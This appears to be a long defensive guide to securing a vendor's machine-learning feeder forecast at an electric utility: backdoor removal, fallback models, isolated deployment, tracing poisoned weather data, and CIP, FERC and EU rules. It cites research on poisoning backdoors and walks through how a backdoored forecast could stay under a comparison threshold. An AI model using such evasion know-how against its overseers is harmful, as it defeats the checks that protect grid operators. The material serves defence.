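An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options than a dishonest developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that nobody can plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection just by choosing the labels of poisoned examples. If a training program can learn to recognise the trigger from 500 labelled examples, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same program and learn it too, so any trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacked model.

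Kaneko tested this on four language models. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. A utility might collect some after an attack, but it has none when it buys the model. The proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness of training, edit the weights or tailor the poisoned inputs to the trigger's secret rule. A dishonest vendor can do all of these, so the result is more reassuring about a stranger who poisons a public dataset than about a vendor.

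### Remove a backdoor without finding it

A utility that suspects a backdoor but can't find it may still be able to weaken it. One way is to fine-tune the model on trusted readings, after which it may stop responding to the trigger. The early road-sign experiments showed that a backdoor can survive this, at least when the user retrains only the last layers.

In pruning, a program runs the model on clean data and removes the units that hardly respond, since they may respond only to a trigger. In a feeder forecast, however, some of these units may respond only to exceptionally cold evenings. If the utility prunes the model with data from a mild year, it could remove units it needs in an emergency.

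TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a trigger worked 90% of the time before the repair and 9% afterwards, the repair cut its success rate by 90%. If the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, it kept about 95% of its original accuracy. The fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

In the image round, a simple form of pruning scored 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method in that comparison scored 0.97 by adding a second network that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. With this method, triggers still worked 7% of the time, and the developers had trained the second network on 288 other models, half of them backdoored. The best fidelity for language models was lower, at 0.52 in late 2024. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains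 unsolved because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the buyer knows something about the correct answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how even an undetectable backdoor can be reduced or removed in some such cases, without access to the weights. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 when the input is 3. To find the answer for 3, the user picks a random number, say 5, and enters 8 (3 + 5) and 5. The model returns 16 and 10, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 6. The attacker couldn't have known which numbers the user would enter.

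Electricity load doesn't follow such a simple rule. One degree of warming may barely change the load on a mild day, but on a hot day it makes people turn on air conditioners. So the utility can't rebuild a forecast by subtraction, and the method's guarantees don't cover a model like this one.

### Compare the options

If doubts remain after testing, the utility has six main options. The costs and risks below are for the feeder forecast.

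| Option | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on trusted readings | A training run and a new trial | The backdoor may survive |
| Prune, then fine-tune | The same, plus tests on extreme weather | The backdoor may survive, or rare-weather forecasts may get worse |
| Retrain from random starting weights on trusted data | Specialist staff and probably some accuracy | Poisoned readings or training code |
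| Run two independently sourced models | A second licence and staff time to examine disagreements | Small false changes, or a fault that both models share |
| Use a simpler model | Some accuracy | Poisoned readings and ordinary errors |
| Refuse the product | The benefit of a better forecast | Only the risks of the utility's existing method |

Fine-tuning and pruning are the weakest choices against a deliberate attack, because the utility can't tell whether they worked without knowing the trigger. They are more useful after an incident, when staff have examples of the trigger and can test whether the model still responds to it.

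Retraining removes the vendor's weights and any backdoor in them. The new model must start from random weights, because starting from the public base model would bring back the gap in its history. Two years of readings from seven feeders are probably too few to train a network with 200 million weights from scratch, so the utility would have to choose a much smaller one. If the utility isn't sure of its own data, it could try the defence proposed in *TimeGuard*, which works during training.

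Comparing the outputs of two models can expose a backdoor if only one of them contains it. Suppose each model has an average load error of 0.19 megawatts, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The models would then differ by more than 1 megawatt in about 0.3% of quarter-hours. If a planner flagged every such difference, seven feeders with 672 load values a day would produce about two false alarms daily. A 1-megawatt threshold would also miss smaller but costly changes. The models need different origins, because two vendors may have fine-tuned the same base model. Comparing their weights could help show whether they did.

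A simpler model might forecast load from the temperature, the time, the day of the week and the load a week earlier. With ten coefficients for each quarter-hour of 14 series, it would have 13,440 parameters instead of 200 million. Engineers could plot all of them and investigate odd patterns, such as a feeder whose load falls when the weather gets colder. A backdoor would be much harder to hide, although someone who poisoned the readings could still bias the forecast.

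The utility can estimate what it would lose in accuracy. Suppose the simple model's average load error is 0.25 megawatts, compared with 0.19 for the vendor's model, and each megawatt-hour of error costs $20:

0.06 megawatts × 24 hours × 7 feeders × 365 days × $20 ≈ $74,000 a year

This is probably too high, because errors on different feeders partly cancel out. If the vendor charges $100,000 a year and the solar forecast doesn't make up the difference, the utility should refuse the product on cost alone.

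If the price is lower, the planner in the running example should probably use the vendor's forecast as advice and run a simple in-house model beside it. The in-house model provides an independent forecast for comparison without another licence, though its larger errors will cause more false alarms. The planner should investigate any large disagreement before scheduling the battery, and rely on neither forecast until they can explain the difference.

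The same arrangement would be too weak if the forecast controlled the battery directly, with no planner to compare the two. For that use, the utility should choose the simple model or one it has retrained from scratch. If neither is accurate enough, a planner should keep scheduling the battery until a vendor offers a model whose history the utility can verify.

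## Deploy the model, limit the damage it can do, and recover

After a model passes every registry check, its files still have to reach the server that will run it. If that server is on an isolated control network, staff have to bring the files in, and somebody could change or swap them on the way. Even an unaltered copy may contain a backdoor that the 30-day trial missed. The utility therefore has to check the files again on arrival, limit what a bad forecast can do, and be ready to replace the model quickly.

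### Move the model into an isolated network

The utility should first decide whether the model has to run inside the control network. CISA prefers that the control network push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing connection back in. A planner who only reads the forecast can do so on an office computer, with the model running on the office network. The case for running the model inside the control network is stronger if battery-scheduling software there needs the forecast and has to keep working when outside connections fail.

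Delivery then takes five steps:

1. An engineer copies the bundle from the private mirror to a staging host, a computer with no other job that sits in a buffer zone between the office and control networks.
2. The staging host checks the vendor's signature, the utility's own approval signature and the bundle's digest, f19b63ae.
3. The engineer writes the bundle and the current signed list of approved models to a disk used for nothing else. A one-way gateway, which lets data pass in only one direction, can replace the disk.
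4. A receiving computer inside the control network checks the utility's signature and every digest before it copies anything to the forecasting server.
5. The forecasting server repeats those checks each time it loads the model and refuses to start the model if any of them fails.

The receiving computer needs the utility's public keys before the first model arrives. Somebody should bring the keys in separately from the model, so that an attacker can't replace both by swapping one disk. A colleague should then compare the keys with a printed copy.

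The three rounds of checks overlap, but they catch different problems. Only the staging host can look up whether the vendor has revoked a certificate. The check on arrival detects a damaged or swapped disk, and the check at load detects a change somebody made on the server months after delivery. Hashing this model takes less than a second, so repeating it adds almost no delay.

CISA also recommends one-way transfers and audited staging areas for data leaving the control network. A model enters the network, so it needs a separate route. The new weather data that the forecast needs every afternoon can come in by the same route. For this data, the gateway should accept only numbers in a fixed format and within sensible limits, such as temperatures between −40 and 50 degrees Celsius.

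### When refusing to start is the greater risk

Suppose the forecasting server restarts two hours before the battery schedule is due, and the model fails the check at load. Somebody may have tampered with the model, but a failing disk or an expired certificate is more likely. If the server refuses to start and the utility has no other plan, the battery may be empty in the evening.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 99 of every 100 failed checks have a harmless cause and one is due to tampering. A day without any forecast or plan costs $1,500, and a day with a tampered forecast costs $30,000. The simple in-house forecast costs about $200 a day in extra errors, based on the earlier estimate of $74,000 a year.

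| Response to a failed check | Cost of 100 failed checks |
|---|---|
| Refuse to start, with no other plan | 100 × $1,500 = $150,000 |
| Ignore the failure and start anyway | 1 × $30,000 = $30,000 |
| Refuse to start and use the simple forecast | 100 × $200 = $20,000 |

Refusing costs least when there is a fallback. Without one, it costs five times as much as ignoring the failure, and staff would soon look for a way to turn the check off. Ignoring failures is also riskier than the table shows, because an attacker who learned that staff ignore them would take advantage of it.

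The server should keep the previous approved version and the simple forecast on its own disk and check both every day, so that staff know they work before they need them. An attacker who wants the previous version to run could damage the current one, so the server should fall back only to a version that is still on the signed list, and staff should investigate every mismatch. If both forecasts fail, the battery can follow a fixed timetable, charging from 01:00 to 04:00 and discharging in the evening.

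A field controller that refuses to start its small fault-detection model could leave a dangerous fault undetected, but starting a tampered copy could disconnect a healthy line. The conventional protection relays should work without the model in either case.

CISA similarly advises operators to have a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control when performance or safety falls below thresholds the operator sets. It also tells operators to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

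The US agency NIST is still preparing more detailed guidance for critical infrastructure, which would cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system gets worse gradually instead of stopping suddenly. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April 2026, outlines the planned guide but gives no instructions for achieving either.

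Manual control may not last long enough to be the only fallback. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (described in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The question was about whole operations, and scheduling one battery by hand is much easier. But a replacement for the feeder model needs a 30-day trial, so the fallback has to work for at least a month.

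### Reject impossible forecasts

A separate program should check each forecast against physical limits before anyone uses it. On a feeder with 5 megawatts of solar panels, it would reject a forecast of 6.2 megawatts at midday or of any solar output at night. The list of installed panels has to be kept up to date, or the program will reject correct forecasts after customers add more panels.

The program should reject the whole day's forecast rather than lower the 6.2 to 5. A value of 5 megawatts would look normal to the planner but might still be far too high, and the other 95 values came from the same faulty model. The limits should be in a file that the vendor can't change, because an attacker who could edit both the model and the limits would raise the limits.

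These checks can't detect a forecast that is plausible but wrong. Suppose thick cloud will hold solar output to an average of 1.2 megawatts between 11:00 and 15:00, but a backdoored model predicts 3.5 megawatts. The forecast stays below 5 megawatts and has the profile of an ordinary bright day. The midday load is 2 megawatts, so the planner expects a surplus of 1.5 megawatts for four hours, enough to fill a 6-megawatt-hour battery. But the cloud leaves no surplus, so the battery stays empty.

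With the correct forecast, the planner would have charged the battery overnight at, say, $50 a megawatt-hour. If evening power costs $300, the mistake costs:

6 × ($300 − $50) = $1,500

An attacker who can choose the day would wait for a shortage. At an evening price of $5,000, the same mistake would cost 6 × $4,950, or about $30,000.

### Compare the forecast with an independent one

The utility's simple forecast may expose the error. Suppose the utility sets off an alarm when the two forecasts of midday solar output differ by more than 1.2 megawatts, which happened on 2% of days over the past year. The table shows what the two checks would do on the cloudy day. All outputs are midday averages, and the actual output is 1.2 megawatts in every case.

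| Vendor's forecast | Simple forecast | Physical limit | Comparison | Energy missing from the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 MW | 1.5 MW | Rejected | Not needed | None, if the planner uses the simple forecast |
| 3.5 MW | 1.5 MW | Passed | Flagged, difference 2.0 MW | None, if the planner acts on the alarm |
| 2.6 MW | 1.5 MW | Passed | Passed, difference 1.1 MW | 2.4 MWh |
| 3.5 MW | 3.3 MW, because of false weather data | Passed | Passed, difference 0.2 MW | 6 MWh |

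In the third case, an attacker guesses the limit and stays just below it. The planner expects a surplus of 0.6 megawatts for four hours, so 2.4 megawatt-hours are missing instead of 6. The comparison doesn't stop the attack, but it cuts the loss on the shortage day from about $30,000 to $12,000.

As the last case shows, if both models use the same weather data, somebody who falsifies the cloud forecast can make both wrong, and their agreement then gives the planner false confidence. The simple model should use a different weather service that gets its forecasts from a different source.

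If each of seven feeders has an alarm on 2% of days, the planner gets about 51 alarms a year, nearly all of them false. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events, and warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. A planner who has seen 50 harmless alarms may dismiss a real one. Including both forecasts and the latest cloud forecast in the alarm helps the planner check it in a few minutes.

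If the planner can't find an explanation before the schedule is due, the safest choice is a plan that works reasonably well under either forecast. Here, that means charging the battery overnight for $300, which wastes some money if the day turns out sunny. For a decision about voltage, however, high solar output could be the greater danger, so the planner can't always assume that the lower forecast is safer.

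### Limit what the forecast can change

A rule based on measurements can catch a bad forecast that has passed both checks. By 11:30 on the cloudy day, the solar meters show about 1.1 megawatts and the battery is not charging. Ordinary control software, with no machine learning, can then charge it from the grid at 2 megawatts from 12:00 to 15:00. If midday power costs $80 a megawatt-hour, the wrong forecast costs 6 × ($80 − $50) = $180, compared with $1,500 for an empty battery on an ordinary evening. The rule should use the battery's own charge level, because an attacker who planted the trigger in the solar readings might be able to falsify those readings as well.

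The forecasting server has to write 1,344 numbers a day to one database table, where the scheduling software can read them. It doesn't need permission to send commands to the battery, open a breaker or change a transformer tap. If the utility later lets the forecast control the battery, the battery's own controller should enforce the charging limits, and the forecasting server's account should not be able to change them.

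Operators should also limit what a model can read. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports on a US government advisory of 19 August 2026 about attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, which run equipment in energy, water and other industries. Attackers used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory and programs. The agencies believe the attackers were using read access to study their targets and prepare for later changes. The feeder forecast needs meter totals but not the controllers' programs, so its account shouldn't be able to read those programs.

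CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. For an AI system that does change control settings, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as points where a person can step in. The system should also have its own identity in the logs, so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

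Human approval becomes less useful if planners stop thinking about what they approve. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skill to work without it. The utility could have its planners schedule the battery without the vendor's forecast one day a month, which would keep them in practice and test the fallback.

Later guidance on AI agents, which can act without waiting for a person, is stricter. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released it on 1 May. It advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). The same priority makes sense for the feeder forecast once it controls the battery directly, even though it is not an agent.

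### Trace a poisoned dataset

Suppose the vendor retrains the feeder forecast in March 2027, and the utility approves the new bundle, a05d7c31, in May. On 14 June, the weather service reports that an intruder has been altering cloud values in its archive since 10 January. Every file the service has supplied from the archive since then is suspect.

Staff search the provenance records for files from this archive received on or after 10 January. From each file, they follow the digests to the weights trained on it, then to converted copies of those weights and the servers that loaded them. The table shows invented results for six models.

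| Model | What its record contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Feeder forecast, approved May 2027 | Weather file e4c20a96, received 3 March 2027 | Affected |
| Copy of that forecast for a field controller | Compiled from the same weights; no dataset of its own | Affected through its parent |
| Transformer-temperature model | Weather file 0c93fe58, received 20 February 2027 | Affected |
| Feeder forecast, approved May 2026 | Weather file 51e7a2d8, received 4 March 2026 | Not affected by this alteration |
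| Simple in-house forecast | The same file, 51e7a2d8 | Not affected by this alteration |
| Storm-outage model from another vendor | "Withheld by vendor" | Unknown |

A search for digest e4c20a96 alone would have missed the transformer model. Its developers had ordered archive data for a different period, so their file has a different digest even though it contains some of the same altered values. The records therefore need the source and the date of receipt as well as the digest. The search also has to trace each model's starting weights, which can pass on a backdoor.

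The utility should stop using the storm-outage model until its vendor says in writing whether it used the archive. The contract should require the vendor to answer such questions and to report faults.

### Remove the affected models and keep the evidence

Recovery of the feeder forecast could then go as follows:

1. The planner switches to the simple forecast, and staff disconnect any equipment that an affected model controls.
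2. Before anyone deletes anything, the security team copies the affected bundles, the altered weather files, the saved inputs and forecasts, and the logs of the registry and servers. It records a digest of each copy and who has handled it, and puts the copies in write-once storage.
3. Two approvers sign a new list of approved models that leaves out the affected versions and includes the May 2026 forecast, f19b63ae.
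4. Staff take the new list to every isolated server and field controller, then check the digest of the model that each one is running.
5. The forecasting team runs f19b63ae on recent days with known results before the planner relies on it.
6. The vendor retrains from the public base model with clean weather data, and the utility starts a new 30-day trial.

Servers need the new list because the signatures on the poisoned models are still valid. A server that restarts with the old list would run a05d7c31 again, and every check would pass.

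The utility has to restore the May 2026 forecast as a complete bundle, and the live data may have changed since the utility last used that forecast. If the newer version takes cloud cover as a percentage and the older one expects a fraction, a reading of 80 would make the restored forecast meaningless.

The restored forecast will also be out of date. If the feeder now has 6 megawatts of panels instead of 5, the midday solar forecast will be about a sixth too low. The planner can correct this by hand, multiplying by 6/5, until the retrained model is ready.

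Investigators will want to repeat the bad forecasts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* points out that this can be difficult because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. It is easier with a feeder forecast, which normally gives the same or nearly the same answer when run on the same inputs, software and hardware. But the utility must have saved the inputs as they arrived that afternoon, since later corrections to the meter readings would change the result. If the model reads seven days of history for 14 series, it uses 9,408 values. At 8 bytes each, that is about 75 kilobytes a day before the weather data, so the utility can afford to keep the inputs for years.

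There is still little official advice on incidents like this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, covers a May meeting of more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and to write related guidance on incidents involving training data, models and the supply chain. The plan has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so a utility shouldn't wait for the new guides to write and rehearse its own procedure.

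### A utility that has only file names

Suppose another utility runs the same six models but has only a folder of files with names such as "forecast_final.bin", "forecast_final_2.bin" and "weather.csv". After the weather service's warning, its staff can compute digests, but these only show which files are identical, not which weather data went into which model. Somebody may also have overwritten the "weather.csv" that the vendor used with a newer file.

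This utility has to suspect all six models and ask every vendor what it remembers. Staff may overlook the copy in the field controller, because compiling the model changed its name and bytes. They could compare weights to find out whether two models are related, but that wouldn't identify the training data.

The utility with provenance records can use two of its six models immediately. The other utility also has two sound models but can't tell which they are, so it has no fallback it can trust. It might restore "forecast_final.bin" because the name sounds older, then find out later that an engineer had copied the poisoned version over it in May.

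### When the earlier version shares the bad data

A week into the investigation, the weather service finds that the intruder had in fact been altering the archive since January 2026. The vendor received weather file 51e7a2d8 on 4 March 2026, so the forecast the utility has just restored is affected too. The restored version's files are intact and its signatures valid, but it may respond to the same trigger as the newer version.

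The mistake would be hard to notice because the restored model might work well for months if the trigger didn't appear. Staff should restore the latest version whose data and starting weights all predate the alteration or come from a different source. If the date of the alteration is uncertain, they should assume the earliest plausible one.

The only older version dates from when the feeder had 2 megawatts of panels, so it would predict only about a third of the midday solar output, which is too inaccurate to be useful. The simple in-house forecast also used file 51e7a2d8, so it can't be relied on either.

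The battery can follow its fixed timetable until staff have a clean forecast. The simple model is the quickest to replace because its 13,440 coefficients take little computing to refit. Staff can use weather data from another supplier, plot the new coefficients to look for odd patterns, and test the refitted model on stored days before the planner uses it. The vendor's model will take longer because it needs clean data, a full retraining from the base model, and another 30-day trial.

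## Put the requirements into contracts and show compliance

The recovery plan for the feeder forecast depends heavily on the vendor's cooperation, which the utility can insist on only if a law or the contract requires it. The laws cover less than a buyer might expect, so most of the vendor's duties have to come from the contract.

### Systems that the North American rules cover

NERC's critical-infrastructure (CIP) standards bind utilities in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They protect the bulk electric system, which is mainly transmission lines and large power stations. Utilities sort the computer systems that support this equipment into high, medium and low impact, by how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. CIP-013, on supply-chain risk, and CIP-010, on configuration changes, apply to high- and medium-impact systems.

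The feeder forecast is probably outside both standards. NERC counts a computer as critical only if its failure or misuse could affect the bulk system within 15 minutes, but a planner reads this forecast hours before the battery responds. Local distribution is also mostly out of scope. NERC's recently approved version, *CIP-010-5*, covers all bulk-system facilities of most registered organisations but only certain equipment belonging to distribution providers.

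The forecast could come into scope without any change to the model. If the utility connects the forecast directly to a large battery on the transmission network, a false value might take effect within minutes. If the server is inside a control centre's protected network, it could also become what NERC calls a protected cyber asset, a computer that shares a network with critical systems.

For low-impact sites, such as many solar farms, the main new duty concerns vendors' remote access. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003-9 has required operators to know when a vendor is connected, according to pv magazine's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026). The rule covers two-way connections but not one-way data feeds, so it would apply when a vendor logs in to replace a model but not when it only receives meter readings. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability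 of American Power Grid* reports that FERC has also approved CIP-003-11, which adds password protection for remote users and intrusion detection at these sites.

### What CIP-013 and CIP-010 require

CIP-013-2 requires a written plan for managing supply-chain risk. A presentation from Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, lists the vendor controls the plan must address. They include notice of incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, coordination of remote access, and checks on the integrity and authenticity of the vendor's software and patches.

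The utility must follow its plan, but CIP-013 explicitly excludes the terms of the contract and the vendor's performance. A utility could therefore ask for signed releases, be refused, address the risk another way and still comply.

Part 1.6 of Requirement R1 in CIP-010-4 is more specific and requires a utility to verify the identity of the software's source and the integrity of the software it received before making certain software changes. Barragan writes in *Supply Chain Considerations* that this covers operating systems, firmware, commercial software, open-source software and security patches. She also notes that NERC and its regional bodies made supply chains a focus of their compliance monitoring for 2026, largely because of malicious software, so a utility can expect questions about these checks.

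According to NERC's *CIP-010-4 Summary of Changes* (2020), the duty to verify software applies only "when the method to do so is available" from the software's source. If a vendor publishes neither signatures nor digests, the utility may be unable to verify the software and not be required to. A contract that requires signed releases closes this gap.

### Do model weights count as software?

The standards don't mention model weights, so the answers in the table are interpretations, not official rulings. The answers assume the model runs on or supports a high- or medium-impact system.

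| How the model arrives | CIP-010's check of source and integrity | CIP-013's supply-chain plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a commercial forecasting program | Probably applies, because the model is part of the program | Applies |
| As a package made for one utility | Unclear, because it may count as custom software | Applies, because it is a vendor's product |
| As new weights for a program already installed | Unclear, because weights may count as data | Probably applies, but the plan should mention model updates |
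| As a service on the vendor's cloud | Probably doesn't apply, because the utility installs nothing | Probably applies, because the plan covers vendors' services |

CIP-010 requires utilities to include custom software in the baseline, the recorded configuration of each system, but Part 1.6 does not require them to check its source and integrity. Because the vendor fine-tuned the feeder model for one customer, a utility could argue that the model is custom software and therefore exempt from this check.

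New weights can change a forecast more than a new version of the program would. The argument for treating them as data is that the program reads them much as it reads a settings file and doesn't execute them. But NERC's *CIP-010-3 R1.6 Software Integrity and Authenticity* traces the rule to an order in which FERC wanted utilities to verify software and patches before installing them, and that purpose applies equally to weights.

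Rules about installation are harder to apply to a cloud-hosted model. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, Keirsten Brager warns that a vendor's model update can alter what an operator sees without changing the CIP-010 baseline. Ampyx Cyber sells compliance advice, but her point follows from the fact that the baseline records what is on the utility's own systems.

The safest policy is to treat every new set of weights as software. Checking the feeder model's signature and digest is much easier than arguing with an auditor about whether its weights count as software.

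### FERC Order 912 and the draft CIP-013-4

In Order 912, issued on 18 September 2025, FERC found gaps in these standards and told NERC to fix them. Under the current rules, a utility can assess a product when ordering it, store it for years and then install it without reassessing it. FERC (2025) wants a maximum time between assessment and installation, periodic reassessment of products and vendors under contract, and a process to document, track and respond to every risk found. It also wants supply-chain rules to cover protected cyber assets, which could include a forecasting server inside a control centre's network.

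FERC dropped a proposal that would have required utilities to validate the information vendors give them, and instead encourages utilities to do so voluntarily. Even the revised standard may therefore not require anyone to check whether a vendor's account of a model's training data is true.

FERC's documents differ on NERC's deadline. The order's opening gives NERC 18 months from the date of issue, which would be 18 March 2027. A FERC press release gives 18 months from the effective date in late November 2025, which would be late May 2027. NERC is working to the later deadline, since *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) gives a completion date of 21 May 2027.

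NERC has responded with a draft standard, CIP-013-4, and related changes to CIP-010. Under the 30 April 2026 version, a utility would need a new assessment before deploying a product if the last one was more than 24 months old for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. Each utility would choose how often to reassess after deployment.

NERC planned a 45-day comment and ballot period from 26 May to 9 July 2026. Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* describes the text in this initial ballot as draft 1, and later drafts may change the intervals. The standard won't bind utilities until FERC approves it, and the draft then gives them at least 18 months to prepare. If FERC approved it on 1 September 2027, it would take effect on 1 April 2029.

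The draft would apply to products, not individual machines. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) gives the example of ten identical relays with the same firmware, which together need only one assessment. The FAQ doesn't discuss models, but the same reasoning suggests that one assessment could cover a model on ten servers if the digests match. A retrained version arguably needs its own assessment because it behaves differently.

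FERC's directive includes spare equipment and emergency repairs, so a utility that needs a backup model in an emergency could face a delay. Suppose a utility assessed a model for a high-impact system in May 2026 and kept it as a backup. If the current model failed 27 months later, in August 2028, the draft rule might require a new assessment before the utility could deploy the backup. Reassessing stored models every year would avoid this delay.

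The FAQ also says that if a vendor goes out of business, the utility no longer has to assess the vendor but still has to assess the product. That assessment is much easier if the utility has a copy of the provenance record.

### The US order on foreign grid equipment

A separate rule could make a model's country of origin important. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of 26 August, lets the Secretary of Energy block purchases of foreign-produced grid equipment that pose an undue risk. The order covers associated software and digital services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of certain foreign governments. The Secretary may also impose conditions on equipment already in use and, in some cases, order its removal.

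The order excludes local distribution, so it probably doesn't reach the feeder forecast. A similar model built into the control system of a foreign-made battery at a transmission substation might be in scope. It is unclear whether the order covers a model that an American vendor fine-tuned from a foreign base model. Equipment manufacturers have asked for clearer rules on software whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*).

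The Department of Energy asked for comments by 9 October and must publish implementing rules by 24 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). The rules may come late or not at all. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* notes that a similar order from 2020 lapsed a year later before any rules were issued. Trabish's *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (2026) reports that industry groups support the 2026 order's aim but want restrictions to depend on what equipment can do, not where it comes from.

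That criticism is stronger for models than for electrical transformers. A backdoor can come from a poisoned dataset in any country, and a domestic vendor can fine-tune a foreign model. But a utility can't determine even where a model came from unless the vendor names its base models.

### European Union duties

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it fails. The Act's recitals exclude components intended only for cybersecurity.

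A model that detects a fallen line and disconnects it would probably qualify. The feeder forecast probably doesn't qualify while it only helps a planner schedule a battery, because an error costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. The answer would be less clear if the utility used the forecast to keep voltage within safe limits. Under the Act, a utility that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes over the duties of the provider, normally the system's maker. This is another reason to state the permitted use in every approval.

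These duties would affect a model's records most:

| Subject | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Documentation | The provider describes the origin and cleaning of the training data and any pretrained models it used, and keeps the documents for ten years |
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the provider and the operator each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
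| Security | The provider takes suitable measures against poisoned data, tampered pretrained components and misleading inputs |
| Human oversight | A person can monitor the system, override its output and stop it |
| Suppliers | The provider and its suppliers agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs |

Most publishers of free, open-source components are exempt from the duty to sign a supplier agreement. The publisher of the public base model might therefore have no duty to the vendor, but the vendor would still have to document how it used the model.

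These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for electricity supply and the other high-risk uses that the Act itself lists. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU product-safety laws. A system on the market before the duties begin generally comes under them only after a significant change in its design. The vendor should record why it believes a yearly retraining is or isn't such a change.

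Other EU laws create duties that don't depend on whether a model is high-risk. The NIS2 Directive, which each member state puts into national law, requires electricity companies above a certain size to manage the security of their supply chains, including the weaknesses of each direct supplier. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a vendor that takes a week to report tampering doesn't make the company miss them, but it does leave a tampered model running for that week.

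The EU also has a cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows, Regulation 2024/1366. It applies to organisations whose failure could disturb those flows. Its supply-chain controls include traceability from development to delivery and the right to audit suppliers. A small distribution company may fall below its thresholds.

The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the manufacturer rather than the utility. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also keep a software bill of materials and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A forecasting package with preprocessing code is software under this law. A weights file sold alone is less certain to qualify, because the law defines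 software as computer code.

### Advice that isn't binding

Several official documents recommend asking vendors for more than the laws require, but they aren't binding on utilities. In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners tell operators to demand that vendors be open about how their products use AI. They also advise settling how a vendor may use operational data, and asking whether a product can run without the vendor's cloud and with its AI features turned off.

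US defence and intelligence guidance from March 2026 extends ordinary supply-chain checks to training data and models. NIST's planned guide for AI in critical infrastructure was only a concept note in April 2026, so a vendor's claim to comply with it means very little.

NERC's *Supply Chain Procurement Language* (2025) may be more useful for wording contracts. It recommends reviewing a contract when the product changes, the vendor merges with another company or renewal approaches. It also recommends regularly reviewing terms for AI and cloud services, because older contracts may not cover the risks of those services. The guideline is mainly for the bulk electric system, but NERC encourages utilities to apply the same approach to other equipment. A distribution utility could therefore use it for the feeder forecast, even though the binding standards probably don't apply.

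The guideline advises caution with bills of materials, which most vendors still find hard to produce in a credible, standard form. A clause that demands "an AI bill of materials" may therefore be hard to enforce. It is better to list the required facts, such as the base model's digest and the dates of the training data, and let the vendor choose the format.

### Contract clauses and the evidence for them

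The table applies this advice to the feeder forecast. The time limits are suggestions for this purchase, not legal minimums.

| Clause | What the vendor agrees to do | Evidence an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Deliver signed statements about data, training, conversion and tests with every version | Digests that link the trained weights, 6be2d709, to the delivered bundle, f19b63ae; dated entries for anything withheld |
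| Signed releases | Sign the whole bundle under one agreed identity | Log of the check on arrival; a test in which an altered file fails |
| Named base models | Give the publisher, revision and digest, and ask before changing the base model | Revision e03f5b71 and digest 2fa98c60 in the record; written consent to any change |
| Data use | Train only this utility's model on its readings | Training platform's list of datasets; records of who accessed the readings |
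| Notice of changes and faults | Give 30 days' notice of a new version and report suspected tampering within 24 hours | Dates of notices, compared with release dates and the vendor's incident log |
| Operation without the vendor's cloud | Supply a model that runs for at least 60 days without a connection to the vendor | Log of a test with the connection unplugged |
| Right to disable AI features | Let the utility turn off each AI feature without losing the others | List of features; record of a test with the forecast turned off |
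| Exit | Provide files, records and help for six months after the contract ends | Restored copy running on the utility's own server |

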